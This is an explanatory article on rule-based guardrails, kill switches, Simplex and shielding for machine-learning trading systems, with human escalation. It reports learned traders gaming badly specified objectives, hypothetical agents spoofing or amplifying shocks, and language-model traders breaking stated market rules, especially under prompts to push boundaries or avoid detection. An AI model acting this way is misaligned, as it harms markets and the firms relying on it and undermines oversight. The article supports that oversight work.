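# Simple rule-based limits on machine-learning trading systems, with escalation to humans

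## Automated trading and the use of learned models in it

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by computer programs that work out when to trade, how much and at what price, and send the orders to a market themselves. Firms have traded this way for decades with programs whose rules were written by engineers. Some now replace part of those rules with a learned model, a program trained on data to choose trades. Nobody can read through such a model and list what it will do, so a firm that uses one needs another way to limit what it does. One option is to put a short list of readable rules between the model and the market, each checking a measured quantity such as the size of an order. The firm then sends some of the cases that break a rule to a person.

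### Orders, the order book and positions

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated number of shares. A market order takes the best prices available at that moment. A limit order names the worst price the sender will accept, and waits if nobody will meet it. (Traders also say "limit" for a cap that a firm sets on its own trading, such as a maximum order size. The two uses have little to do with each other.)

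The exchange keeps the waiting orders in an order book, sorted by price. For a stock trading near $40 a small piece of the book might look like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $40.02 | | 4,000 |
| $40.01 | | 2,500 |
| $40.00 | 2,000 | |
| $39.99 | 3,000 | |
| $39.98 | 5,000 | |

A market order to sell 10,000 shares would use up all three rows of buyers, at an average price of about $39.987, and the best remaining bid would then be $39.97 or lower. The seller's own order would push the price down. Traders call this market impact, and it is the main reason a large sale takes hours.

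Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time. They earn the gap between the two prices, which is one cent here, and take the risk that the price moves while they hold the stock. A trader's position is what it holds at any moment. A trader that has sold more shares than it owns, usually by borrowing the extra shares, has a short position and loses money if the price rises.

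### Selling 500,000 shares in a day

Suppose a firm holds 500,000 shares of this stock, worth about $20 million, and wants to sell them all by the close. On an ordinary day 10 million shares change hands, so the sale is 5% of the volume. A sale of that size is routine unless the firm handles it badly, in which case it can move the price. A US trading session lasts six and a half hours, or 390 minutes, so selling at an even pace means selling about 1,282 shares a minute.

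The selling program can send up to 20 orders a second, and most of the risk comes from that speed. At 100 shares an order, it could sell 2,000 shares a second, while the whole market averages about 427. It could offer the entire holding in a little over four minutes. A fault could then keep it selling for another minute, unnoticed by a supervisor who had turned away to answer the phone. If buyers took those shares, the firm would have an unintended short position of 120,000 shares, worth $4.8 million.

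An execution algorithm carries out a decision to sell that somebody has already made, by cutting the large order into small ones and placing them. For an order of 500,000 shares, the simplest hand-written version sells 1,282 shares every minute of the trading day. A common refinement follows the expected pattern of trading volume. If 12% of the day's trading usually falls in the first half hour, the program sells 60,000 shares in that half hour. This version aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of the day's trades, weighted by trade size. An engineer who has the code and the volume forecast can predict at 9 a.m. roughly what the program will be doing at 11 a.m.

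### What changes when the algorithm is learned

A learned optimiser is a model trained to choose trades that maximise a score, such as profit or low trading cost, and nobody has written its decision rule by hand. For the sale of 500,000 shares the obvious score is cost. If the price is *p*₀ when the sale begins, and the model sells *n*ₖ shares at price *p*ₖ in its *k*-th trade, then the cost is

C = Σ *n*ₖ (*p*₀ − *p*ₖ), where the *n*ₖ add up to 500,000.

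With a starting price of $40.00 and an average sale price of $39.94, C is $30,000. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for a task like this, the model tries out actions in a simulated market and receives a score after each run, here −C. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make actions that led to good scores more likely. After many simulated days, the result is a function that takes the time left, the shares left and the state of the order book, and outputs an order. It may sell faster when there are many buy orders, or hold back in response to patterns no trader would have thought of, and a firm uses it for this ability.

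Using a learned model makes a trading system's behaviour hard to foresee. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, gave an example in a session that appears in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He and his colleagues let learning algorithms set prices for an asset in an experimental market. The algorithms typically settled on prices that were not the most competitive, although nobody had coded them to do so. Foucault said the researchers could easily describe this behaviour but found it very difficult to predict or explain. The experiment concerned price-setting in an artificial market, so it cannot show how often a selling program would surprise its owner.

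A firm can give a learned model only part of the job. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, distinguishes several degrees of use in *AI in Trading* (February 2026), a review that draws on discussions with its member firms. The most commonly cited use is to supply inputs. For example, a learned model forecasts price and volume for a VWAP algorithm, while hand-written code still splits the order and schedules and sends the pieces. At the next degree, a learned component makes a narrow choice inside the system, such as which of several exchanges should receive an order. Bots meant to replicate a trader's judgement go further still. A model that picks the time, size and price of every order in the $20 million sale is well along this scale, even though a person decided to sell.

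### Two ways for a learned trader to go wrong

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall gave a speech on learned models in trading, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the stability of the UK financial system. He called the speech an extended thought experiment about possible future systems and said he had not seen them in the market at the time. His distinction between two ways in which deep learning fails has nonetheless held up well. He calls it model failure when the model does not do what it was asked to do, and model misspecification when it does but the request was a mistake.

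Hall illustrated model failure with an example from image recognition. In 2014 researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a human to notice, and a neural network then classified the animal as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". He added that a person watching would find it extremely hard to know whether the flip was an error or a response to something real in the pattern of prices, which matters for any design that relies on human judgement.

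For misspecification he used the example of a machine told to maximise paperclips, which ends by turning everything into paperclips. The same problem could arise in the $20 million sale if the firm scores the model on the average price of the shares it sells and forgets to penalise it for shares left over at the close. The model could then learn to sell 50,000 shares at the best moments of the day and stop, which would earn an excellent score but leave the firm with 450,000 shares. A cap on order size would catch many panda-type failures, because a sudden "strong sell" tends to produce large or rapid orders. It would not catch this one, because each order is harmless on its own, so the firm would need a rule about how many shares may remain by a given hour.

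Hall's own example of a bad objective was more worrying. A trading model that profits from predicting what other traders will do might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable. It would then have a reason to amplify a shock, and its behaviour on a normal day might not reveal this. FMSB describes a similar hypothetical case involving learned market makers in corporate bonds. One agent treats a fall in price as a signal to trade, does not detect that its own trading caused the fall, and trades faster. Another, trained for good execution, learns that it can improve its chances of a trade by placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, which nobody would have asked the agent to do. FMSB calls the behaviour conceptually possible and does not report that it has happened.

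Hall did not think training could remove these problems. Extensive testing helps, including tests with inputs built to fool the model, but a simplified explanation of a neural network only approximates it, and the same explanation can fit several subtly different models. Retraining a model on new conditions is also risky because it can overwrite what the model learned before. He concluded that trading algorithms must have internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch that cancels an algorithm's open orders and stops new ones. He also described a less dangerous arrangement, which he understood to be current practice, in which deep learning is used to find trading signals and simpler, more predictable algorithms trade on them.

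### How far autonomy has gone by late 2026

In professional markets, the arrangement Hall described in 2024 still looks like the norm. FMSB found that firms use learned models inside larger trading systems, under controls that do not use AI, and that human traders can intervene. Firms do not run the models as standalone traders or give them full autonomy. In another of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into signals, other models to estimate risk and trading costs, and reinforcement learning to decide how to execute trades and adjust the prices clients see. Every trade must then pass automatic checks on position, size and price. These checks are separate from the learned models, whereas Hall also described limits built into the algorithm.

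The review reports what practitioners told their own standards body, and they have reason to describe their systems as well supervised. Supervision is also weaker than approval, since nobody approves each order from a program that can send 20 a second. FMSB notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. "Not fully autonomous" means that a person can step in, but they may not do so in time.

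Surveys from the second half of the year show a similar pattern. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, 80% of 196 UK financial firms were deploying AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, though the sample covers financial services generally and some of the firms presumably have no trading desk. iAfrica's *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI* reports that, among managers who said how they use AI, 90% use it for research and 2% for trading and execution. Hong Kong institutions appear slightly more willing to use agents in trading. The securities regulator's survey of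 July and August, summarised in HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, found that 30% of institutions were using agents, some of them for trading-related activities.

Traders do not expect AI agents to replace them soon. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders are not neutral judges of whether a machine can replace them, but *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, November 2026) similarly reports that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production, while autonomy lagged behind.

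Trading contests between language models provide one reason for the caution. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, in which eight models each received $10,000 in each of four two-week competitions in US technology stocks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the portfolio as a whole lost about a third of its capital. The losses are weak evidence, because two weeks is a short test and newer models have since appeared. The differences in behaviour are more relevant to setting limits, since under the same prompt one model placed 158 trades and another 1,418.

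Retail brokers have gone further than the professionals. The US broker Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, where an agent can trade only with the money the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of each trade, can disconnect the agent at any time and bears the losses. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and the broker was rolling out built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and require it to seek approval before each transaction. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* reports that the US chief executive of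 Moomoo, which opened agentic trading in April, estimated that agents could execute some 20% of the broker's volume by the end of the year.

By late 2026 an amateur could let a language model trade unattended, which most professional firms would not do. The amateur trades smaller sums, but also sets the caps and may be the person keenest to take risks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer whose agent, trading in a simulated account, kept drifting towards large, steady companies. He repeatedly pushed it into riskier trades. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, had already named agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's intent as a risk in its 2026 supervisory report.

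### The design as a whole

A firm can use the learned optimiser for the $20 million sale while limiting what it can do. The model proposes an order, say 3,000 shares at $39.98. A guardrail, which is a check outside the model that can stop an action from reaching the market, compares the proposal with a few written limits and allows, alters or blocks it. Within those limits the model acts without human approval, which is known as limited autonomy. A breach occurs when a proposal or the state of the account falls outside the limits. Because nobody can keep up with 20 orders a second, the system first responds to a breach automatically, by dropping the order, switching to a fallback such as the plain schedule of 1,282 shares a minute, or, in a bad case, triggering the kill switch. A named person decides questions that no threshold can settle, such as whether to keep selling after the price has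 dropped 4% on a rumour.

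## What a guardrail is and where it sits

An engineer can write a guardrail as a function of two inputs, the current state *s* and the action *a* that the model proposes. The function returns one of four verdicts:

g(s, a) ∈ {allow, alter, block, escalate}

An altered order usually goes to the market with fewer shares, and an escalated one waits for a named person to decide. In the sale of 500,000 shares, *s* contains the number of shares left to sell, the best prices on each side of the book, the recent trading volume and the orders already sent, while *a* is a number of shares and a price. The guardrail does not take the model's weights or reasoning as inputs, so the firm can test the guardrail without understanding the model and does not have to change it after retraining the model.

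The simplest guardrail is a rule-based classifier made up of a few readable conditions on measured quantities. It is a pre-trade check if it runs before the order leaves the firm. A hard limit blocks an order automatically, while a soft limit only raises a warning, which a person may accept or override.

*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), a design for crypto trading agents, spells the function out. If the verdict is "block", the program rejects the request or permits only a trade that shrinks the position, and it logs the rule and the state of the account. Otherwise it looks for the permitted action closest to the request:

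a′ = argmin D(b, a), over all b in F(s),

where F(s) is the set of actions permitted in state *s* and D measures how far apart two actions are. The program then sends nothing if the agent is trading too often, and checks the expected price and the trading venue. For order size the formula is less grand than it looks. If the cap is 5,000 shares and the model asks to sell 8,000, the closest permitted order is 5,000.

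Altering an order can itself cause harm. *Optimal trading* (2021) deals with a formula for the best selling pace that sometimes turns negative, which means that a program with stock to sell starts buying. The paper warns that replacing every negative number with zero may badly affect the trading process, because the rest of the plan assumes that those trades will happen. It proposes putting the constraint into the optimisation instead, so that the plan allows for it from the start.

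Which program enforces the limit also matters. In *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), a learned execution agent, the code that converts the network's output into a number of shares also caps the shares per step, so no output can exceed the cap. But a mistake in that code may cause both the model and its limit to fail. A separate program that checks orders just before they reach the broker or exchange does not share that mistake.

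### A rule list for the $20 million sale

A guardrail for the sale could consist of four rules:

- An order may be for at most 5,000 shares.
- Its price must lie within 1% of the midpoint, which is halfway between the best bid and the best offer.
- The new order plus all orders sent in the last five minutes may not exceed 10% of the market's volume in those five minutes. On average about 128,000 shares trade in five minutes, so the cap averages about 12,800.
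- The new order plus all open orders may not exceed the shares that remain to be sold.

Suppose that at 11:00 the firm still has 380,000 shares and no open orders. The best bid is $40.00 and the best offer $40.01, so the midpoint is $40.005 and the price band runs from about $39.61 to $40.40. In the last five minutes the market has traded 130,000 shares and the model has sent orders for 9,000. The model then proposes three orders.

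| Time | Proposed order | Size | Price | Five-minute total | Shares left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Sell 3,000 at $39.98 | Pass | Pass | 12,000 of 13,000 | Pass | Allow |
| 11:00:01 | Sell 4,000 at $40.00 | Pass | Pass | 16,000 of 13,000 | Pass | Alter to 1,000 |
| 11:06:00 | Sell 2,000 at $4.00 | Pass | Fail | 2,000 of 12,000 | Pass | Block and escalate |

A person who saw only the order for 4,000 shares would have no reason to object to it. It fails only because of the orders the model sent before it. Cutting it to 1,000 shares is reasonable because nothing suggests that the model has malfunctioned, only that its orders would exceed the pace the firm permits.

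The $4.00 order looks like a misplaced decimal point. In an ordinary book it would do little damage, since a sell order takes the best bids first and would fill at about $40. If the buyers had withdrawn, however, it would keep selling all the way down. The guardrail could move the price to $39.61, the closest permitted value, but it would then be sending an order from a program that has just shown it has the wrong price. Blocking the order and telling someone is better. (By 11:06 the earlier orders have dropped out of the five-minute window, and the market has traded 120,000 shares in the new one, so the cap is 12,000.)

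The exact wording of the rules matters. If the volume rule counted only completed sales, a model that sends 20 orders a second could send orders for 60,000 shares before the first report of a sale came back, and all of them would pass. Counting orders when they are sent prevents this, but it also restricts the model when its orders go unfilled.

With these rules in place, a faulty model can sell about 12,800 shares, worth about $512,000, in five minutes of average trading. Selling the whole holding would take at least 195 minutes, instead of four without the rules. The model also cannot build up a short position if the firm's record of its own orders is correct.

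The list still doesn't catch a model that sells 50,000 shares and stops. To catch it, the firm needs a rule on the shares left at each hour. It also has to call the function that checks the rules on a timer, with "no order" as the proposed action, because a function that runs only when the model proposes an order won't run after the model stops.

### What a limit can cover

Limits on single orders are the easiest to write because they need only the order and a reference price. Regulators require some of them. Limits on cumulative activity, such as the volume rule, also need a record of earlier orders. They reduce the damage that a fast program can do with many small trades.

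Limits on positions and losses apply to the whole account. Pishehvar (2026), in *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application*, describes a machine-learning system for small investors that has both kinds of limit, although it has not yet opened to real users. A single order may be worth at most $5,000 by default. One stock may make up only a set fraction of the portfolio, trading halts after a set daily loss, and the system may invest idle cash only up to a set rate. These limits apply at the broker connection, outside the model.

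A loss limit can stop a desk from trading, but the desk can still lose money on the shares it holds. If it halts after losing $100,000 and still holds 250,000 shares, every further 40-cent fall in the price costs it another $100,000. Another rule in Pishehvar's design has the same problem. A language model reviews each recommended trade and can suppress or flag it, but never propose one. If a stock's price moves 10% or more over ten days, the model must suppress the trade, which turns a recommendation to buy or sell into one to hold. After a 10% fall, the rule would therefore block a sale when holding may be riskier, though Pishehvar considers it safe because the reviewer can only narrow what the system does.

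Limits on permitted types of strategy are the hardest to write. A ban on spoofing, for example, depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the orders when placing them. An honest market maker also cancels most of its orders, because it has to move its quotes whenever the price moves, and the messages that reach the exchange can be identical. A firm could use a measurable substitute, such as flagging any program that cancels 90% of its large orders within a second, but this would catch some honest market makers and miss a spoofer that waited two seconds.

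In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such substitutes work. They generated trading records containing five kinds of manipulation and chose 900 records to be classified, half of them manipulative. They gave each of these records, with up to four neighbours on either side, to a detector with hand-written thresholds and to a logistic regression, a basic statistical model trained on 900 other labelled records. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of manipulation that is caught, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

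| Pattern | Hand-written rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trading (trading with oneself) | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Spoofing | 83.4% | 100.0% |
| Pump and dump | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| Churning (repeated pointless turnover) | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| Marking the close (pushing the closing price) | 53.1% | 100.0% |
| Overall | 70.0% | 89.2% |

About a fifth of the rule-based detector's alerts were false, and it missed more than a quarter of the manipulation. The regression got perfect scores with the same evidence, so the detector's thresholds did not use all the useful information. Those scores deserve limited weight, however, because the same templates generated the training and test records. Real manipulators don't follow templates, and honest orders vastly outnumber manipulative ones in a real market, so a far larger share of alerts would be false.

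Sometimes a firm can avoid the problem by withdrawing a permission. The model in the $20 million sale has no reason to buy. A fifth rule, "sell orders only", would stop it from placing fake buy orders to lift the price, without anyone having to judge its intentions. A market maker cannot use this rule because it has to quote both buy and sell prices.

### Penalties, prompts, surveillance and signals

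Firms have several other ways of influencing a learned model, and it is easy to mistake them for guardrails.

One is a penalty in the training score. *Optimizing Execution Cost Using Stochastic Control* (2019) sets an upper and a lower bound on the fraction of the remaining shares that a program trades at each step, and adds a penalty to the cost when the program goes outside them. The penalty for trading too little is milder early on, when there is still time to catch up. A penalty discourages a breach but does not prevent it. If the penalty is $500 for an order above 5,000 shares, and an order for 20,000 would save $2,000, a model that has learned correctly will send the large order. Hall raised a related problem in his speech. Whatever measure goes into the reward becomes the target, and if it is only a proxy for what the firm wants, the two may later diverge.

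He also discussed training a model on the regulatory rule book itself and was cautiously optimistic. Managers would have to keep reinforcing the rules in case the model forgot them, and test whether it had learned to comply or only to avoid detection. A guardrail needs neither precaution because it applies to each order regardless of what the model has learned.

With a language model, a firm can also write the rules into the prompt. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models that traded cryptocurrencies and US stocks with simulated money for about 30 days in April and May 2026. The prompt separated hard constraints from preferences and told the models which took priority, and a program then scored every decision. GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of 0.682 on the hard rules, which is too low for a hard limit. On a combined score for hard and soft rules, the five models ranged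 from 0.612 to 0.872. These models are no longer the newest.

Surveillance means inspecting orders and trades after they are made. It can use the whole day's record, so it is better than a pre-trade check at detecting patterns like churning. But it only produces an alert, and the selling program can send 600 more orders in the 30 seconds a person takes to open the alert.

Hall considered it less dangerous to have a simple algorithm trade on learned signals. In that arrangement the simple algorithm chooses the orders, whereas a guardrail lets the model choose them within limits. The simple algorithm will still act on a bad signal, though. If a model wrongly forecasts three times the usual volume for the next half hour, a VWAP program sells three times as fast, so a firm with this arrangement still has a use for the volume rule.

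### Experiments on stating rules and enforcing them

Luo and colleagues also tested language models as traders. In each session, a model had $100,000 in simulated cash and 30 decisions to make over ten days. The prompt stated the market's rules, including bans on trading when the price had moved more than 10% since the previous close and on selling shares the day they were bought. A separate program checked every order against these rules and the account, and rejected orders had no effect. The researchers built in price jumps of about 15%, up on the fourth day and down on the seventh, to trigger the price rule.

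| Model | Orders rejected | Orders breaking a market rule | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% |

The program rejected the remaining orders for reasons such as a lack of cash or shares. All three models had been given the rules and still submitted orders that broke them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also took part but completed too few sessions for an average. Astra's rate is low partly because it submitted no orders in some sessions, and these count as sessions with no rejections. Excluding sessions without orders raises Astra's rate to about 15.5% and Claude Fable's to about 12.9%, which makes Astra's the higher of the two.

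The prompts pushed the models towards breaches. In a third of the planned sessions, the models were told to care only about profit and "Push every boundary", and in another third they were told to avoid detection. Half the sessions also cast the model as an aggressive trader. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% in these sessions, against 3.2% when it was cast as a conservative trader. The price paths differed between the groups, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the wording. A firm would presumably not write such prompts, but it might well train a model on profit alone, which would create similar pressure.

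ReguSim cannot show how much safer a gate is than a prompt, because all the current runs used both. It also does not test whether a gate can fail, because the program that blocked the orders also defined what counted as a breach. The models kept no memory of earlier messages, so they had little chance to learn how to get around rejections. Orders always filled and never moved the price. Some rejections also depended on facts missing from the prompt, such as how many shares the model had bought that day. In sessions that included the missing facts, the rejection rates were 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable, but there were too few matched sessions to tell whether the added facts helped.

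In a further experiment, four language models judged whether a trading program should accept 256 orders submitted by an older DeepSeek model. The program had rejected half of them. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. With an added instruction to check each limit explicitly, it accepted 2. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind. Even so, the result supports leaving the model's reasons out of g(s, a), since an explanation can only give the checker grounds to excuse a breach already evident from the numbers.

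In the other study, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined four AI agents run by their employer, Hygentra AI, which is building a trading platform for retail investors and brokers. The study covers 2,627 positions from February to August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. Only 483 positions involved real orders. For each position, the model chose the asset, the direction, a profit target and a stop (the loss at which to close the position). A separate execution engine then opened and closed the position.

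The study found that 97.5% of all losses, added up in percentage terms, fell within the declared stops, and that no agent accepted a larger stop after losing. The study describes this as discipline, but the engine closed the positions, and in a simulation a stop fills at or near its set price almost by construction. The 97.5% figure shows that the engine mostly worked, but it is weak evidence of what the models would have done without it.

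The two failures are more informative. Each agent was supposed to hold at most five positions at once, but one reached seven and stayed above the limit for 28 days. The study lists this limit among the rules in the agent's prompt and elsewhere calls it an enforced ceiling. It was not enforced in this case, since a working pre-trade check would have refused the sixth position. In the second failure, a configuration setting switched off the engine's stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August, while the company was moving its infrastructure. The models did not cause this. The strongest upward moves of the period fell within those 13 days.

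The study had no comparison group of agents trading without controls, so it cannot show that the controls reduced losses. It does show that an agent can obey its limits and still lose money. The busiest agent passed nearly every test and lost 0.043% per trade on average. By the study's calculation, it would still have lost 0.023% if every stop had worked perfectly.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had to supervise programs they could not verify long before learned trading models existed. One answer is the Simplex architecture, associated with the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally used to test complex new controllers (whatever steers the system) on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while the system was running. In Simplex, a decision module chooses between a complex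 controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee and a simple one that is trusted to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller may be a neural network or even a human pilot. In one system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the simple controller is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the exact condition for switching. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. An admissible state is also recoverable if the simple controller can take over from there and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. When the complex controller proposes an action, the decision module checks whether the action would leave the system in a recoverable state. If not, the simple controller takes over. Because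 the module checks only at intervals, engineers commonly leave a margin based on how fast the state can change between checks.

Suppose the firm must sell all 500,000 shares by the close, and its simple controller is a schedule that sells at 10% of market volume. If trading is spread evenly over the day, this is about 2,564 shares a minute. With *m* minutes left, a state is recoverable as long as no more than 2,564 × *m* shares remain. The model could therefore sell nothing until 12:45, halfway through the session, and the schedule could still sell all the shares by the close. With a check every minute, the module would have to switch to the schedule at about 12:44.

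The guarantee depends on the volume forecast. If afternoon trading runs at half the usual rate, the schedule sells 250,000 shares by the close and leaves the other 250,000 unsold. The switching logic has worked as designed, but the state that looked recoverable at 12:44 was not. Aircraft designers can use the laws of motion to predict how fast a plane will climb, but no similar law guarantees a minimum trading volume for the afternoon.

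Simplex also assumes that the safeguards run, an assumption that failed in Hygentra's August outage. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the simple controller execute correctly in every cycle, and that a fault in the operating system can crash them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate chip. A trading firm can similarly run the guardrail on a different server from the model.

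According to *S3A*, the module in earlier designs decided when to switch based only on the physical state of the system. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module also monitors the proposed actions. A trading guardrail needs to monitor both the account and the proposed orders, because an order for 100,000 shares can do damage before anything in the account has changed.

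### Shielding

Shielding works out the safe actions in advance. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described it for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and supply a simplified model of the environment that lists what could happen after each action. An algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can always stay safe, whatever the environment does, and records the safe actions in each. The resulting shield either offers the agent only those actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

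Formally, the agent and shield together never violate the rule (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), which is a stronger guarantee than a low probability of breach. The agent can be arbitrarily complicated, since the shield depends only on observed behaviour, the rule and a model of the environment. The need for this model is the method's main downside, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, because somebody must already know approximately which actions are unsafe, and when. In that paper's experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better.

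Some trading rules need only a simple model of the environment. One example is "never sell more than remains". If 4,000 shares remain and 3,000 of them are in open orders, the worst case is that all those orders fill, so a new order is safe if it is for 1,000 shares or fewer. This limit requires no forecast, because the market cannot buy more shares than the firm has offered.

A rule such as "never lose more than $100,000" is different because the engineers must assume a largest possible fall in price before the desk can sell, and the proof covers only falls up to that size. If they assume 1%, or 40 cents on a $40 stock, the shield allows a holding of up to 250,000 shares. If bad news then takes the price down by 5% before anybody can trade, a desk with the full holding loses $500,000.

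### Constrained decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, called a cost, and puts a bound on it:

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

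Here *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost, *d* is the bound, and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which is still cited in recent work on trading under inventory limits, such as *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (2026). A common way to solve the problem is to maximise *r* − λ*c*, where λ is the weight on the cost, and to raise λ while the average cost exceeds the bound. This resembles adding a penalty to the training score, but the method searches for the right size of penalty, so the engineer does not have to guess it.

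The bound applies to an average, which makes it a poor substitute for a hard limit. Suppose a firm requires that its model oversell by no more than 100 shares a day on average. A model that doesn't oversell on 249 days but oversells by 25,000 shares on the 250th meets the requirement and leaves the firm with an unintended short position worth $1 million. The four-rule list would have stopped the model at the first excess share.

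An average is more suitable for quantities that a firm cannot control order by order, such as how much the cost of a sale varies from day to day. Vyetrenko and Xu (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution*, trained an execution agent to minimise cost while keeping its variance within a limit, and expressed the result as small decision trees that a person can read. They trained the agent in a simulator that used historical data to estimate how the market would respond to its orders. If real buyers respond differently, the variance can exceed the limit even though the training went as planned.

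## Why the rules are kept simple, and what that costs

A firm that uses a few readable rules to control a learned model deliberately gives up precision. The argument for doing so is that engineers can check a short list of rules in full, a computer can run them in microseconds, the log shows which rule blocked an order, and the rules need little data, which matters because trading disasters are rare. If all this is true, it may be worth blocking some harmless orders to have a guardrail the firm can rely on.

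### Testing the premises

The four rules for the $20 million sale compare a few numbers with thresholds, so an engineer can test each rule at its threshold. An order for 5,000 shares should pass the size rule and an order for 5,001 should not. Four rules that can each pass or fail have 16 combinations of results, few enough to test one by one. Thirty rules have more than a billion. The combinations matter when one rule alters an order before another rule checks it. A firm that adds a rule after every mishap may therefore end up with a list that is easy to read but has too many combinations to test.

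Even a complete test of the rules does not check the data they use. Suppose a fault in the data feed counts every trade twice. The volume rule would still pass every test, but when the market trades 130,000 shares in five minutes, the program would record 260,000 and the rule would let the model sell 26,000 shares instead of 13,000.

The need for speed is no reason to prefer hand-written thresholds to a small statistical model, because both are fast enough. At 20 orders a second, the guardrail has 50 milliseconds for each order. Comparing a few numbers takes a tiny fraction of that, and so does running a small learned classifier. A logistic regression with seven inputs, for example, needs only seven multiplications and a sum. The time limit does rule out asking a person about every order, or a large language model that takes seconds to answer.

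A better reason for simple rules is that they make the log easy to understand. From the entry "Volume rule: 16,000 against a cap of 13,000", the desk can see what happened and what would have to change for the order to pass, which it couldn't learn from a neural network's score of 0.83. The entry still doesn't show why the model proposed the order. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued more generally that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then explain them afterwards. Such an explanation must be wrong in places, she argued, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. She also argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.

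Readable models are sometimes less accurate. In the manipulation test by Luo and colleagues, a logistic regression clearly beat the hand-written thresholds. But a logistic regression is also readable, since it is only a weighted sum and anyone can print out the weights. The result is a reason to fit the numbers to data while keeping the model readable.

Some simple limits can be set without data on past disasters, and the size cap is the clearest example. A firm that never wants more than $200,000 at stake in one order divides by the $40 share price and gets 5,000 shares. A learned classifier, however, needs examples of harmful orders. If a selling program goes badly wrong on one day in ten years, ten years of records contain one example. The firm can simulate more, but the classifier then learns the kinds of failure that the simulator's designers thought of. Most caps are harder to set than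 the size cap. The firm's accounts don't determine whether the volume cap should be 8% or 10%, so somebody has to study past trading to choose.

### Evidence from bank failures

Economists have also tested the claim about scarce data on the problem of predicting which banks will fail. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued for simple measures in a 2012 speech at the Jackson Hole symposium, *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without calculating the frisbee's path. Haldane and Madouros compared two measures of a bank's capital, the money its owners lose before its creditors lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-based ratio does the same but gives less weight to assets that seem safer, which should make it more accurate.

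The main sample was about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets each, 37 of which failed in the financial crisis. The failed banks had started with leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-based ratios did not differ significantly. But among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-based ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not.

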